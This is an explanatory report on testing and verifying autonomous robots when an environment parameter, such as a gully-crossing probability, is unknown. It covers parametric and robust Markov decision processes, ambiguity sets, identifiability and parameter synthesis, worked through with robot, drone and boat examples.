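# Testing autonomous systems when environment parameters are unknown

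## What is parametric ambiguity, and why does it matter in testing?

Parametric ambiguity means having to build, run or test a system without knowing the value of an environment parameter, a quantity that depends on the place and its weather and affects the outcome of every run. It arises in testing autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions, because testers often have to work in one place and predict what will happen in another. For example, a wheeled robot that carries supplies across gullies may succeed in 95% of its crossings on a dry test range but be intended for a wet valley. Its success rate in the valley is an unknown parameter that could be 90% or 40%.

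The field of test and evaluation has to deal with this. Testing means running the system under recorded conditions, and evaluation means judging from the records whether the system is fit for its job. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, describes four steps in designing a test. Testers identify the system's intended tasks, the outcomes they can measure and the conditions likely to change those outcomes. Then they pick test points, the combinations of conditions under which to run the system, so that they can infer how it performs across the whole range of conditions. A trial is one run of the system on a mission, in simulation or in the field, at one test point. A campaign is the whole planned series of trials, and a sweep is a series in which the testers deliberately set a condition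 to different values.

Engineers usually describe the robot's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP, as Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, define it, consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For the robot the states might be "near side", "far side" and "stuck". On the near side it has two actions, driving straight across or taking a longer way round. The entry for driving across, on the range, is

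P(far side | near side, drive across) = 0.95,

and the remaining 0.05 goes to "stuck". A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, while more elaborate ones also use the history of the run. A planner looks for the policy that makes some quantity as large as possible, here the probability of reaching the far side.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls that assumption restrictive, and it fails in the valley, where an unknown number, θ, replaces the 0.95. If θ is 0.9, driving across may still be better than going round, but if θ is 0.4, the same policy may put the robot in the mud day after day, even though nothing is wrong with it by the range's standards. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*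 (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes it as well documented that a policy can do severely worse when the transition probabilities behind it are incorrect. Badings and colleagues make the stronger claim that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive even to small changes in those probabilities.

### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists distinguish risk from ambiguity. Under risk, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, while under ambiguity the probabilities are also in doubt. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921, using "uncertainty" for what later authors call "ambiguity". Ellsberg (1961) gave what became the standard illustration in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

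Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Ambiguity*, recount an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are each red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the player isn't told the mix in urn B. She wins 100 euros if she draws a black ball, and most people choose to draw from A. If they chose A because they suspected that B had fewer black balls, they should switch to B when the prize is for red instead, but many stay with A. No single probability for urn B fits both choices, because black and red would each need a probability below one half. Ellsberg considered such behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and concluded that no meaningful probabilities could be inferred from it.

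Researchers still disagree about how strong the aversion is. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three securities. One paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two with unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. On average, the choices pointed to mild ambiguity aversion. A model of ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 42.9% of the people, while a model in which people use one fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 44.8%.

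The urn example applies to testing, whatever people's tastes, because "one half" for urn A comes from a count of the balls, whereas "one half" for urn B comes from having no reason to favour either colour. One objection to this distinction is that a tester can still assign probabilities to the possible values of θ and go back to treating everything as risk. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), who train artificial agents to respond differently to risk and to ambiguity, grant in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that this is a fair objection. Assigning probabilities works up to a point, but the tester then has to keep the whole spread of values, not just its average.

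Suppose a mission consists of ten crossings, each with probability θ of success, and the tester treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so that the average is one half. If the ground changes so much that θ is drawn afresh for each crossing, the chance of ten successes is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If one value of θ holds for the whole valley, the chance is the average of θ¹⁰ over the interval, which is 1 in 11. Both descriptions give a 50% chance of success for any single crossing, but their chances for the whole mission differ by a factor of more than ninety. Benyamine and colleagues call the first situation resampled and the second static. In the static case, crossings tend to keep succeeding at a good site and keep failing at a bad one, so early crossings carry information about later ones. Treating all values of θ as equally likely is still a guess, so that part of the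 objection to treating ambiguity as risk remains.

Engineers make much the same distinction under other names. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability of the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force twice, the car will not reach exactly the same speed, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, and a better scale would reduce it. Badings and colleagues add that the engineers have no logical ground for treating the mass as random unless they also know how likely the various masses are. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that for MDPs, aleatoric uncertainty is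 also called internal uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty is also called parametric uncertainty.

The unknown crossing probability, θ, combines the two, since it is epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric quantity. After several thousand crossings in the valley under steady conditions, a tester would have a close estimate of θ but still couldn't be sure how the next crossing would turn out. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as learning reducing ambiguity to risk. Testing can narrow down θ, but it can't remove the spread of outcomes that remains when θ is known, because that spread is a property of the robot and the ground.

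Sources use several names for the same idea. Bäuerle and Rieder write of "model ambiguity" when an unknown parameter enters the transition law, and distinguish it from "operating risk". Benyamine and colleagues call the doubt "epistemic uncertainty" and their models of it "ambiguity-averse MDPs". *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) concerns MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on parameters with unknown distributions. The phrase "ambiguity parameter" is even more likely to confuse readers, because Dembo and colleagues use it for a number that describes a person's attitude to ambiguity. In this report, it means the unknown quantity in the environment.

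### Other things that go by the name of ambiguity

If an operator tells the robot to "bring the crate to the bridge" when there are two bridges, the instruction is ambiguous. The uncertainty is about what the operator wants, so it would be resolved by asking the operator, not by collecting more data about mud.

Ambiguous sensor images are closer to parametric ambiguity, but they create uncertainty about the robot's state. A camera may be unable to tell wet mud from shadow, even if the chance of crossing wet mud is known precisely. This is usually modeled as a partially observable MDP, in which the system receives observations that depend on the state and maintains a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Some parametric ambiguity can be modeled the same way. Badings and colleagues describe models in which the true environment is one of a finite list of MDPs. Every such model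 can be rewritten as a partially observable MDP by adding the environment's identity to the state as a hidden component, so an unknown θ with a few possible values becomes a hidden component that never changes. The difference still matters to a tester, because a better camera helps distinguish mud from shadow, while learning θ takes repeated crossings.

Missing model structure is the most troublesome of these related problems. A tester who is uncertain only about the value of θ assumes that θ includes every quantity that matters. Porter and colleagues give an example where this assumption is false. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, as at a kerb. A self-driving car trained and tested in such places may learn to detect the rise and pass every test of edge detection, but then drive off a cliff, where there is no rise. A sweep over θ would miss this fault if θ covered only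 road width, light and speed, because none of those parameters represents the drop.

### Who lacks the knowledge

In a test, a parameter's value can be unknown to the system, the tester, or both. If both have the right value, the only remaining uncertainty is risk. The other combinations call for different kinds of test.

A value may be unknown only to the system, as in a simulation sweep. The tester sets θ to 0.4 in the simulator, withholds the value from the robot's planning software, and runs the mission, then repeats this with 0.5 and so on. Because she set the value herself, she can compare what the robot did with what a planner given the correct value would have done. A sweep can show how the robot performs if θ is 0.4, but not whether θ is 0.4 in the valley.

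A value may also be unknown only to the tester. The robot might measure its wheel slip and compute a good estimate of its chances before each crossing, while the tester sees only successes and failures. Suppliers do keep such data to themselves. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary concerns have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes to their testers. They recommend that testers obtain rights to the data and that systems carry built-in recorders. In this case the tester needs access to the data, and running extra trials to estimate a number the robot has already computed would waste money.

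In a field trial, usually neither the tester nor the system knows the value of θ. Rain has set the condition of the ground, and although the tester can measure soil moisture, no table converts it into a success probability for this robot with these wheels. She therefore has to estimate θ from the same few crossings by which she judges the robot. If the robot gets stuck four times in ten, its policy may be poor, or no policy may have done better in that valley, and she can't tell which from the success count alone. A tester can sometimes determine θ beforehand by flooding one lane of the range and driving a comparable vehicle over it several hundred times, in which case only the system doesn't know the value.

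### Why one success rate is not enough

If the 95% success rate comes from 95 successes in 100 trials on the dry range, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 10,000 trials and the same proportion of successes, it would shrink to less than half a percentage point either side. The extra trials make the estimate more precise only for the dry range, because the interval's width reflects aleatoric variation among trials under the same conditions, and conditions in the valley are different. A tester could spend the whole budget this way without learning anything more about θ.

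If testers mix conditions and report the overall average, that figure depends on the proportions they happened to choose, and it predicts performance only at a site with the same proportions. Suppose a robot's true success rates are 95% on dry ground and 40% on wet ground. The expected average is 89.5% for a campaign of 90 dry trials and 10 wet ones, but 67.5% with equal numbers of each, for the same robot with the same policy. Testers could try to match the campaign to the conditions of actual use, but Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that for autonomous systems the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, even when no adversary is changing them.

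Porter and colleagues therefore want tests to show where the system does better and where it does worse, rather than give a single verdict of "adequate" or "inadequate". Developers can then see what to repair, and users can see when not to use the robot. This requires either testing every condition, which is impractical because there are too many combinations, or having a justified way to infer results for untested conditions from tested ones. Aircraft testers can test near the edges of the flight envelope and use aerodynamics to infer what happens in between. There is seldom a theory that good for an autonomous system's decisions. The robot's behaviour may change abruptly at some level of wetness between those of the dry range and the valley, and a result of 95% at one end doesn't show where.

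## How is an unknown environment quantity written as a parameter?

An ordinary MDP has a number for the probability of every transition. A parametric MDP has a formula in place of some of those numbers. The states and actions stay as they were, and the transition probabilities take the form

P(s′ | s, a; θ),

which is the probability that the system moves to state s′ after taking action a in state s, if the parameter has the value θ. The parameter space, Θ, contains every value that θ may take. Once the tester puts a number in place of θ, each formula becomes an ordinary probability and she has an ordinary MDP. A parametric MDP is therefore a short way of writing down a whole family of MDPs, one for each member of Θ. If several quantities are unknown, θ is a list of numbers.

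The formulas used as transition probabilities must give values between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the moves out of a state must add up to 1. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) deals with Markov chains, which are MDPs with only one action in each state, and allows polynomials such as x² + 2y. In that example, if x is 0.5, y can be at most 0.375. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) also allows ratios of polynomials, but notes that most models use nothing more complicated than p and 1 − p. That is enough for the supply robot, which crosses a gully with probability θ and gets stuck with probability 1 − θ.

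*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes certifying autonomous systems in stages. It uses parameters for design choices, features of the place of use and gaps in the modellers' knowledge. In its example, a drone delivers packages in an area where a ground robot also works. The drone loses its radio connection with probability p₁ and must then land where it is. It regains the connection with probability p₂. An incident occurs if it lands on the ground robot. Buildings weaken the signal, so p₁ is higher in a city than in a suburb.

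The drone's designers might first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal because both depend on signal strength. That leaves one parameter, and on this assumption Bakirtzis and colleagues calculate that the drone completes its mission at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designers need a model with two parameters and have to redo the calculation. A tester who gives two quantities the same symbol is assuming that they are equal in the real environment, and should record that assumption.

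### The two-route example

Suppose the supply robot can take either of two routes to its destination. Route A crosses two gullies. Each crossing succeeds with probability θ, and the mission fails if the robot gets stuck in either gully. Route B follows a road that the tester knows from long use to have a success probability of 0.72. She declares that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.95.

The model needs four states: "depot", "between the gullies", "destination" and "failed". Its transition probabilities are

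P(between the gullies | depot, take route A; θ) = θ

P(destination | between the gullies, drive on; θ) = θ

P(destination | depot, take route B; θ) = 0.72,

and in each case the remaining probability goes to "failed". Route A as a whole succeeds with probability θ², which is 0.36 at the bottom of the declared range and about 0.90 at the top. Since 0.72 lies between these figures, neither route is better over the whole range. Using one θ for both gullies assumes that they are equally hard to cross. A tester who doubted this would write θ₁ and θ₂, and the success probability would be θ₁θ₂.

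The robot may also have its own estimate of θ, which needs a separate symbol, such as θ̂. In *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu (2023) show why, using the example of a car approaching a crosswalk where a pedestrian moves at each step with probability p. At the critical point just before the crosswalk, the car should go if p is below 0.5 and stop otherwise. The car plans with the value it assumes, and Carr and colleagues then compute how the resulting policy performs under the true value. A car that assumes 0.4 when p is 0.1 still correctly goes, but a car that assumes 0.55 when p is 0.45 wrongly stops, even though its estimate is closer to the true value.

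### What the tester claims to know about θ

By declaring the interval 0.6 to 0.95, the tester claims that values outside it are impossible, but makes no claim about which values inside it are more likely. A worst-case figure can depend entirely on one endpoint. If she lowered the bottom from 0.6 to 0.5, the worst case for route A would fall from 0.36 to 0.25, so she needs a reason for choosing the endpoints beyond their being round numbers.

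An interval MDP gives each transition probability its own lower and upper bound. The definition by Suilen and colleagues also requires that if a transition's lower bound is zero, its upper bound is zero too. This keeps the same transitions possible for all values within the bounds, which standard worst-case algorithms often require. The range 0.6 to 0.95 meets this condition, but a range that went up to 1 would not, because at θ = 1 the robot could no longer get stuck.

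Bakirtzis and colleagues also use an interval as a condition for safe deployment, suggesting a requirement that p₁ lie between 0 and 0.15. This interval doesn't describe what anyone knows about a particular city, so somebody still has to find out whether the city meets the condition.

A tester may instead have a finite list of possible values, such as 0.6 for soaked ground, 0.8 for damp and 0.95 for dry. Suilen and colleagues call this a multi-environment MDP. It suits causes that come in distinct kinds, such as a bridge that is either open or closed. The tester must assume that the true value is exactly one of those listed and stays the same throughout the mission. Planning can be hard even with a short list. The best policy may have to remember what has happened so far, because early successes and failures are evidence about which environment the robot is in. Benyamine and colleagues report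 that finding the policy with the best average result is NP-hard even for two environments known to be equally likely, so no known method is fast on every large case.

More general sets are useful when the tester derives the possible values from data. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, study a well-known economics problem in which a manager decides when to replace buses without knowing their future mileage. Their ambiguity set contains every mileage distribution that is consistent with the past data at a chosen confidence level. The manager chooses this level, so two managers with the same data can have different sets and different worst cases. Blesch and Eisenhauer find little guidance in earlier work on how to choose it. Some authors recommend a high level, which ignores how much worse the more cautious decisions perform when the worst case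 doesn't occur.

Such a set can hold parameter values or probability distributions. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, sort the methods into those that are parametric, those based on moments such as the mean and variance, and those based on the discrepancy from a reference distribution. The two kinds of set overlap, since a set of parameter values produces a set of distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, Pandey and Motee (2025) study a group of agents that must agree on a time to meet. The communication delay, the noise strength and the strength of the links between agents each lie within known bounds. Pandey and Motee use those bounds to derive the set of possible distributions for the agents' disagreement. In the same way, "θ is between 0.6 and 0.95" describes a set of distributions over "far side" and "stuck".

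*Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) separates models that have only a set of possible values from models that also have a probability distribution over them. A distribution that the tester adopts before seeing the results is called a prior. It lets her calculate averages and the probability that the robot will meet a requirement, but she has to assign a weight to every part of the range. Giving every value equal weight looks neutral, but the result depends on which quantity she weights equally. If she treats all values of θ from 0.6 to 0.95 as equally likely, the chance that θ exceeds 0.775 is 50%. If she instead treats all values of route A's success probability, θ², as equally likely over the corresponding range, the chance of the same event is about 56%.

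*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses priors for eight transition probabilities of an underwater robot. If the data conflict with the priors for many parameters at once, the method raises an alarm, because the robot may have met something its model doesn't include. Writing a parameter as an interval gives a cruder warning, when the results suggest a value outside the interval.

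A tester who can't defend a single prior can state a set of them. For example, she might say only that the probability of θ being below 0.7 is between 10% and 40%. Her conclusions then become ranges too. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) takes a similar approach. It combines partial or imperfect prior knowledge to produce an interval for each model parameter, where other estimators give a single value.

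A prior contains more detail than a set of possible values, and replacing the set with a prior can reverse a decision. Blesch and Eisenhauer demonstrate this with an urn that contains an unknown share of black balls. A player draws 50 balls with replacement and then guesses the share, and her payment falls with the square of her error. One rule is to announce the share she observed, and another is to move the guess a tenth of the way from the observed share towards one half. If she wants the best worst case over all possible shares, she should use the rule that moves towards one half, but if she considers all shares equally likely and wants the best average, she should announce the observed share. A tester comparing two robots could likewise change her choice when she replaces a set of parameter values with a prior.

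### Letting θ vary with place and time

A single θ represents the ground as the same everywhere in the valley and at all times. If the ground varies, the tester can write θ(x, t), where x is the location and t is the time, but must then decide how the values at different places and times are related.

The most literal approach divides the valley into cells and the day into hours, and gives each combination its own parameter. With 100 cells and 24 hours, that makes 2,400 parameters. Estimating each from ten crossings would take 24,000 crossings, and the estimates would still be rough. Nine successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true success probability anywhere from about 55% to above 99%.

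This table of values assumes nothing about how cells resemble one another, so a crossing in one cell provides no information about its neighbors. It does assume that θ is constant within each cell during each hour. If the 24 hours belong to one particular day, the table is out of date by the next morning. If they stand for any day, the tester has assumed that θ at a given hour is the same every day, whatever the weather.

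Alternatively, she can measure the features of the ground that she thinks matter and use a formula. With slope and rainfall, a logistic function gives

θ(x, t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · slope(x) + β₂ · rain(t)))).

The slope comes from a map and the rainfall from a gauge, which leaves three unknown coefficients. Suppose β₀ is 2.9, β₁ is −0.1 per degree of slope and β₂ is −0.2 per millimetre of rain in the past hour. On flat, dry ground θ is then 0.95. A slope of 10 degrees lowers it to 0.87, and so does 5 mm of rain on flat ground. Together they lower it to 0.71. A crossing of any cell helps to estimate the same three coefficients, and the formula also predicts θ for cells where nobody has driven.

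The formula makes stronger assumptions than the table. Clay and gravel with the same slope get the same θ, because the formula has no term for soil. Each millimetre of rain changes the log-odds, log(θ / (1 − θ)), by the same amount, regardless of the slope or how much rain has already fallen. The success probability also has to fall smoothly, so the formula can't represent ground that holds firm up to 8 mm of rain and then collapses. If the ground does behave like that, more crossings will only make the estimate of the wrong curve more precise. With the table, more crossings in the right cells and hours would eventually reveal the collapse.

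As one compromise, the tester could use five soil types, each either wet or dry, which gives ten parameters. Bakirtzis and colleagues use a very coarse version of the same idea, with a city and a suburb.

The declared range has to agree with whatever form she chooses. With the coefficients above, 10 mm of rain on a 10-degree slope gives a θ of about 0.48, well below 0.6. She would have to exclude such weather from the conditions of use or widen the range. The logistic form does at least always produce a valid probability, since its output lies strictly between 0 and 1. It isn't a ratio of polynomials in the coefficients, which is what some of the tools for parametric models expect, but there is a way round that. If a = exp(β₀), b = exp(β₁) and c = exp(β₂), a slope of s degrees with r millimetres of rain gives

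θ = a·bˢ·cʳ / (1 + a·bˢ·cʳ),

which is such a ratio whenever s and r are whole numbers.

### How long a value lasts

Even at one location, the tester must specify whether θ is static during a trial or resampled at every step. Benyamine and colleagues apply both terms to the full table of transition probabilities, which they call the "kernel" and treat as random.

They illustrate the difference with a system that begins in a state called "Start". At each step in Start, it collects a reward of 1, then either stays with probability X or moves permanently to "End", where it collects nothing. X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. If X is redrawn at every step, only its average of one half matters, and the expected total is 4/3, or about 1.333. If X is drawn once and stays the same, the expected total rises to 2 log 2, or about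 1.386, because some systems keep a large X at every step.

Dynamic programming, the usual method of calculation, also fails in the static case. It computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Here it would add the reward of 1 to the product of the discount (one half), the average chance of staying (one half) and the value of being in "Start" again. With 1.386 as that value, the result is about 1.347, but it should be 1.386. The error comes from giving a system that has stayed once the same value as a new one. Having stayed is evidence of a large X, and among systems that have stayed once, the average of X is two thirds rather than one half.

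Benyamine and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They consider scores that depend only on the distribution of a policy's expected return and never fall when the return rises. For static kernels, dynamic programming is valid in general only for the worst case and the best case. For resampled kernels, it is also valid for the average. It is not valid for percentiles, such as the performance level the system has a 90% chance of reaching, with either kind of kernel. A tester who has a prior over a fixed θ and wants an average should therefore evaluate the whole mission for each value of θ and then average the results.

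In the two-route example, suppose all values of θ in the declared range are equally likely. Route A then succeeds with probability 0.611 if both gullies share one value and 0.601 if each has its own. A tester could ignore this one-percentage-point difference, but the choice between fixed and redrawn values matters more when there are more crossings, as in the earlier ten-crossing mission.

Whether the environment keeps its values or changes them at every step often makes no difference to the worst case. Suilen and colleagues set out a result by Iyengar that the worst case is the same either way if the possible values at each state and action don't depend on those elsewhere, and neither the system nor the environment uses the history of the run. On route A, for example, the worst value is 0.6 at both gullies, so changing the value between them can't make the outcome worse than keeping it at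 0.6.

A parameter described as fixed needs a stated period over which it stays fixed. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* describes a simulation of 50 missions in which the underwater robot's chance of returning from low visibility to normal operation is 0.3 every time, and calls this an ideal case. In the valley, overnight rain might set a value of θ that lasts for a day. Twenty crossings on one morning would then give the tester a fair estimate of that morning's θ, but only one example of how θ varies between mornings. If she treats them as twenty independent examples of that variation, she will be far too confident about the next day.

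When ground dries slowly, θ changes, but its value at noon is close to its value at eleven, so neither description fits. Benyamine and colleagues briefly discuss kernels whose distribution changes over time, but the draws are still independent. A tester can model drift by making the current θ a hidden part of the state, with probabilities of moving up or down. If she can't justify those probabilities, she can instead assume a limit on how fast θ changes. Suppose θ is 0.8 at the first gully. If it stays fixed, route A succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it can fall by at most 0.05 before the second gully, the worst-case probability is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If it can take any value in the declared range, the worst-case probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

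### When the possible values depend on one another

The limit on drift links the value at one gully to the value at the next. Links like this rule out some combinations of values, so a tester who leaves out the links may get a worst case that can't happen.

Suppose a robot boat has to travel down a river and come back. The outbound leg succeeds with probability θ and the return leg with probability 1.5 − θ, because a current that helps the boat one way hinders it the other way. If θ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the mission succeeds with probability θ(1.5 − θ), which is 0.54 at either end of the range and slightly higher in between. The worst case is therefore 0.54. Now suppose the tester records only that each leg succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and lets the two probabilities vary independently. Her worst case is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which would need θ to be 0.6 on the way out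 and 0.9 on the way back. If the requirement was a success rate of 50%, she would reject a boat that meets it at every possible value of θ.

A set in which the probabilities for the boat's two legs can vary independently is called rectangular. On a graph with one leg's probability on each axis, this set fills a square, while the combinations that can occur form a diagonal line across it. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two versions. A set is sa-rectangular if the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of all the others. It is s-rectangular if the probabilities in different states can vary independently, while those for different actions in the same state may be linked. The boat's two legs start from different states, so the link between them violates both conditions.

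Rectangular sets are popular because a planner can find the worst values for one state at a time, which makes the worst case much easier to compute. Suilen and colleagues list worst-case policy evaluation as solvable in polynomial time for sets that are rectangular and convex (any mixture of two possible kernels is also possible). Without rectangularity, it is NP-hard. Ou and Bi describe the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) also describes it, noting that sets with more links between their values give less conservative results but make the problem harder to solve.

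A tester can also lose the links between parameters by accident. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes parameter lifting, an algorithm that checks whole regions of parameter values and begins by dropping all dependencies between parameters. A tester who enters θ and 1.5 − θ may therefore still get 0.36 as the first lower bound. This bound is valid but loose, and splitting the range improves it. If the range is split into ten equal pieces and the legs are treated as independent only within each piece, the lower bound for the boat rises to 0.522.

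Dropping a link doesn't always do harm. The two gullies on route A share one θ, but the worst value for one is also the worst for the other, so the worst case is 0.36 with or without the link. The link matters for the boat because a value that is bad for one leg is good for the other.

When actions in the same state are linked, it also matters whether the environment can react to the system's choice of action. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which one unknown probability, between 0.1 and 0.9, affects two actions in opposite ways. If the probability can depend on the chosen action, it can always take the worse extreme for that action, and the expected reward is 55. If it can't, the worst value for the system is 0.5, and the expected reward is 75. The system can guarantee 75 by tossing a coin to choose its action. The higher figure is right for mud, which doesn't change in response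 to a robot's choice of direction. The lower one would apply to an opponent who watches the robot and then blocks its path.

### Parameters that the results cannot separate

A tester can choose a sensible parameter, give it a defensible range and still be unable to learn its value. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it give different probabilities for the results she records, so identifiability depends on what she records as well as on the model.

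Suppose a delivery counts as a success only if the robot crosses a gully, with probability θ, and its radio then confirms the delivery, with probability φ. If the tester records only success or failure, her results depend only on the product θφ. A robot with θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.6 succeeds in 54% of its missions, and so does one with θ = 0.6 and φ = 0.9. After a million missions, she could be confident of the 54% but still couldn't tell which pair of values was correct. If she started with a prior over θ and φ, the relative probability of the two pairs would stay the same as in the prior, however many missions she ran.

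Both explanations predict a 54% success rate for the next mission, so which one is right may not matter while everything stays the same. It matters once something changes. For example, if engineers install a radio that never fails, the success rate will rise to 90% under one explanation and 60% under the other. To tell the explanations apart, the tester only has to record whether the robot reached the far side.

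The boat has the same problem with a single parameter. Its mission succeeds with probability 0.54 when θ is 0.6 and also when θ is 0.9, so testers can't distinguish these values by counting completed missions, but they can by recording which leg failed.

Sometimes a better record isn't enough, and the tester has to change the conditions of the trials. Suppose she uses the logistic formula, but in every trial the rainfall in millimetres happens to be half the slope in degrees. She can then tell from the results that the log-odds fall by 0.2 for each degree of slope, but not how much of that fall is due to rain. Under the coefficients given earlier, half of it is, but a formula that uses slope alone would fit the results equally well. For flat ground after 10 mm of rain, the earlier coefficients predict a success rate of 71%, while the slope-only formula predicts 95%. More trials of the same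 kind would not show which prediction is better, but a few crossings of steep ground on a dry day would begin to.

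## What can be calculated before any trial is run?

If a tester has a model with finitely many states and knows the robot's policy, she can calculate the robot's chance of success at every value of θ without running a trial. A fixed policy leaves no choices open, so the parametric MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the probability of reaching the destination becomes a formula in θ, which is the robot's success curve. In the two-route example, the curve is θ² for a robot that always takes route A and a constant 0.72 for one that always takes route B.

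The curves cross where θ² = 0.72, at a θ of about 0.849. Route B is better below that value and route A is better above it, which is only the top 29% of the declared range. A planner given the true θ would always pick the better route, so its curve would stay at 0.72 up to the crossing and then rise to about 0.90. To choose a route, the tester only needs to find out whether θ is above or below the break-even value. Learning that θ is 0.65 rather than 0.75 wouldn't change the choice, but learning that it is 0.9 rather than 0.8 would.

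The formula changes if the robot can try again. Suppose that a robot that fails to cross usually slides back to the near side, but that each attempt breaks it with probability 0.05. An attempt then has three outcomes: the robot crosses (θ), breaks (0.05) or slides back (0.95 − θ). If p is the probability that it crosses in the end, then

p = θ + (0.95 − θ)p, which gives p = θ / (θ + 0.05).

The probability p of crossing one gully is 0.92 when θ is 0.6 and 0.95 when θ is 0.95. With two gullies, route A succeeds with probability p², which is between 0.85 and 0.90, so it beats route B over the whole declared range. The break-even value of θ falls to about 0.28. Finding out whether the robot can back out of a gully would therefore help the tester more than any estimate of θ, if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and the wheels haven't dug a deeper rut.

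*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* calls such a formula a "solution function" and describes how programs find it in larger models by removing the intermediate states one at a time. To remove a state, the program connects its predecessors directly to its successors and multiplies the probabilities along the way. If the state has a loop back to itself, the program first deletes the loop and divides the probabilities of leaving the state by one minus the loop's probability. At the gully the loop has probability 0.95 − θ, so the divisor is θ + 0.05, as above. If the policy has not been chosen, the best result at each parameter value is the highest value among the individual policies' curves.

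The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of parameters. If a route crosses ten gullies and each has its own failure probability, x₁ to x₁₀, its success probability is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₁₀). Multiplied out, this expression has 1,024 terms, and each additional gully doubles the number. A large number of states is less of an obstacle. For one circuit model with about 300,000 states, a program found a formula of 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds.

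### Where a requirement holds

A tester often cares less about the whole curve than about whether the robot meets a requirement. Parameter synthesis covers several such questions, including whether any value of θ satisfies the requirement, and which parts of the parameter space satisfy it everywhere, violate it everywhere, or remain undecided.

Suppose the requirement is that route A must succeed at least 72% of the time. Its success probability runs from 0.36 to 0.90 over the declared range, so the range is undecided. The tester splits it at 0.775. In the lower half, even the best value gives only 0.60, so the requirement fails throughout. The upper half is still undecided, so she splits it at 0.8625. Above that point, even the worst value gives 0.74, so the requirement holds throughout. A quarter of the original range is still undecided, and each further split halves it. After five splits,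 about 3% of the range is undecided, around 0.849.

She could judge each piece by its two ends because θ² always rises with θ. Checking only the ends doesn't work for the river boat, whose legs succeed with probabilities θ and 1.5 − θ. If the boat must succeed 55% of the time, it falls short at both ends of its range, where its success probability is 54%, but meets the requirement for every θ between about 0.64 and 0.86. Checking whether a curve only rises or only falls is hard in general, but the layout of the model often settles it with little computation.

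With two parameters, the border between success and failure is a curve instead of a point. Halving the sides of the undecided squares along it roughly halves the undecided area, but roughly doubles the number of squares to check. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), which deals with events that occur at unknown rates, reports that its program settles large areas quickly, then slows exponentially near the border. On a manufacturing model with two unknown rates, the program ran out of time with 2.2% of the space undecided. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* treats full coverage as unrealistic and suggests aiming for about 95%.

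The choice of method can matter more than the size of the model. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* compares two methods on a small network protocol with 33 states and one parameter. Parameter lifting, which drops the links between parameters and then splits regions, settled 64% of the parameter space within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of an hour. A solver using the exact equations settled at least 99% in 15 seconds. Parameter lifting did better on a circuit model with two parameters.

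An undecided strip is still useful for planning trials because it marks the values of θ for which the model doesn't determine whether the robot passes. If the valley's θ might lie there, an estimate of θ has to be very precise to show whether the robot passes.

### What more parameters cost

Exact solvers can handle only a few parameters, and parameter lifting can handle about 15 at most if the links between them matter. Halving the range of each of 15 parameters produces 32,768 regions, most of which may need to be split again. Testing individual values is quick for each one, but *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) notes that this method's performance drops sharply beyond about ten parameters.

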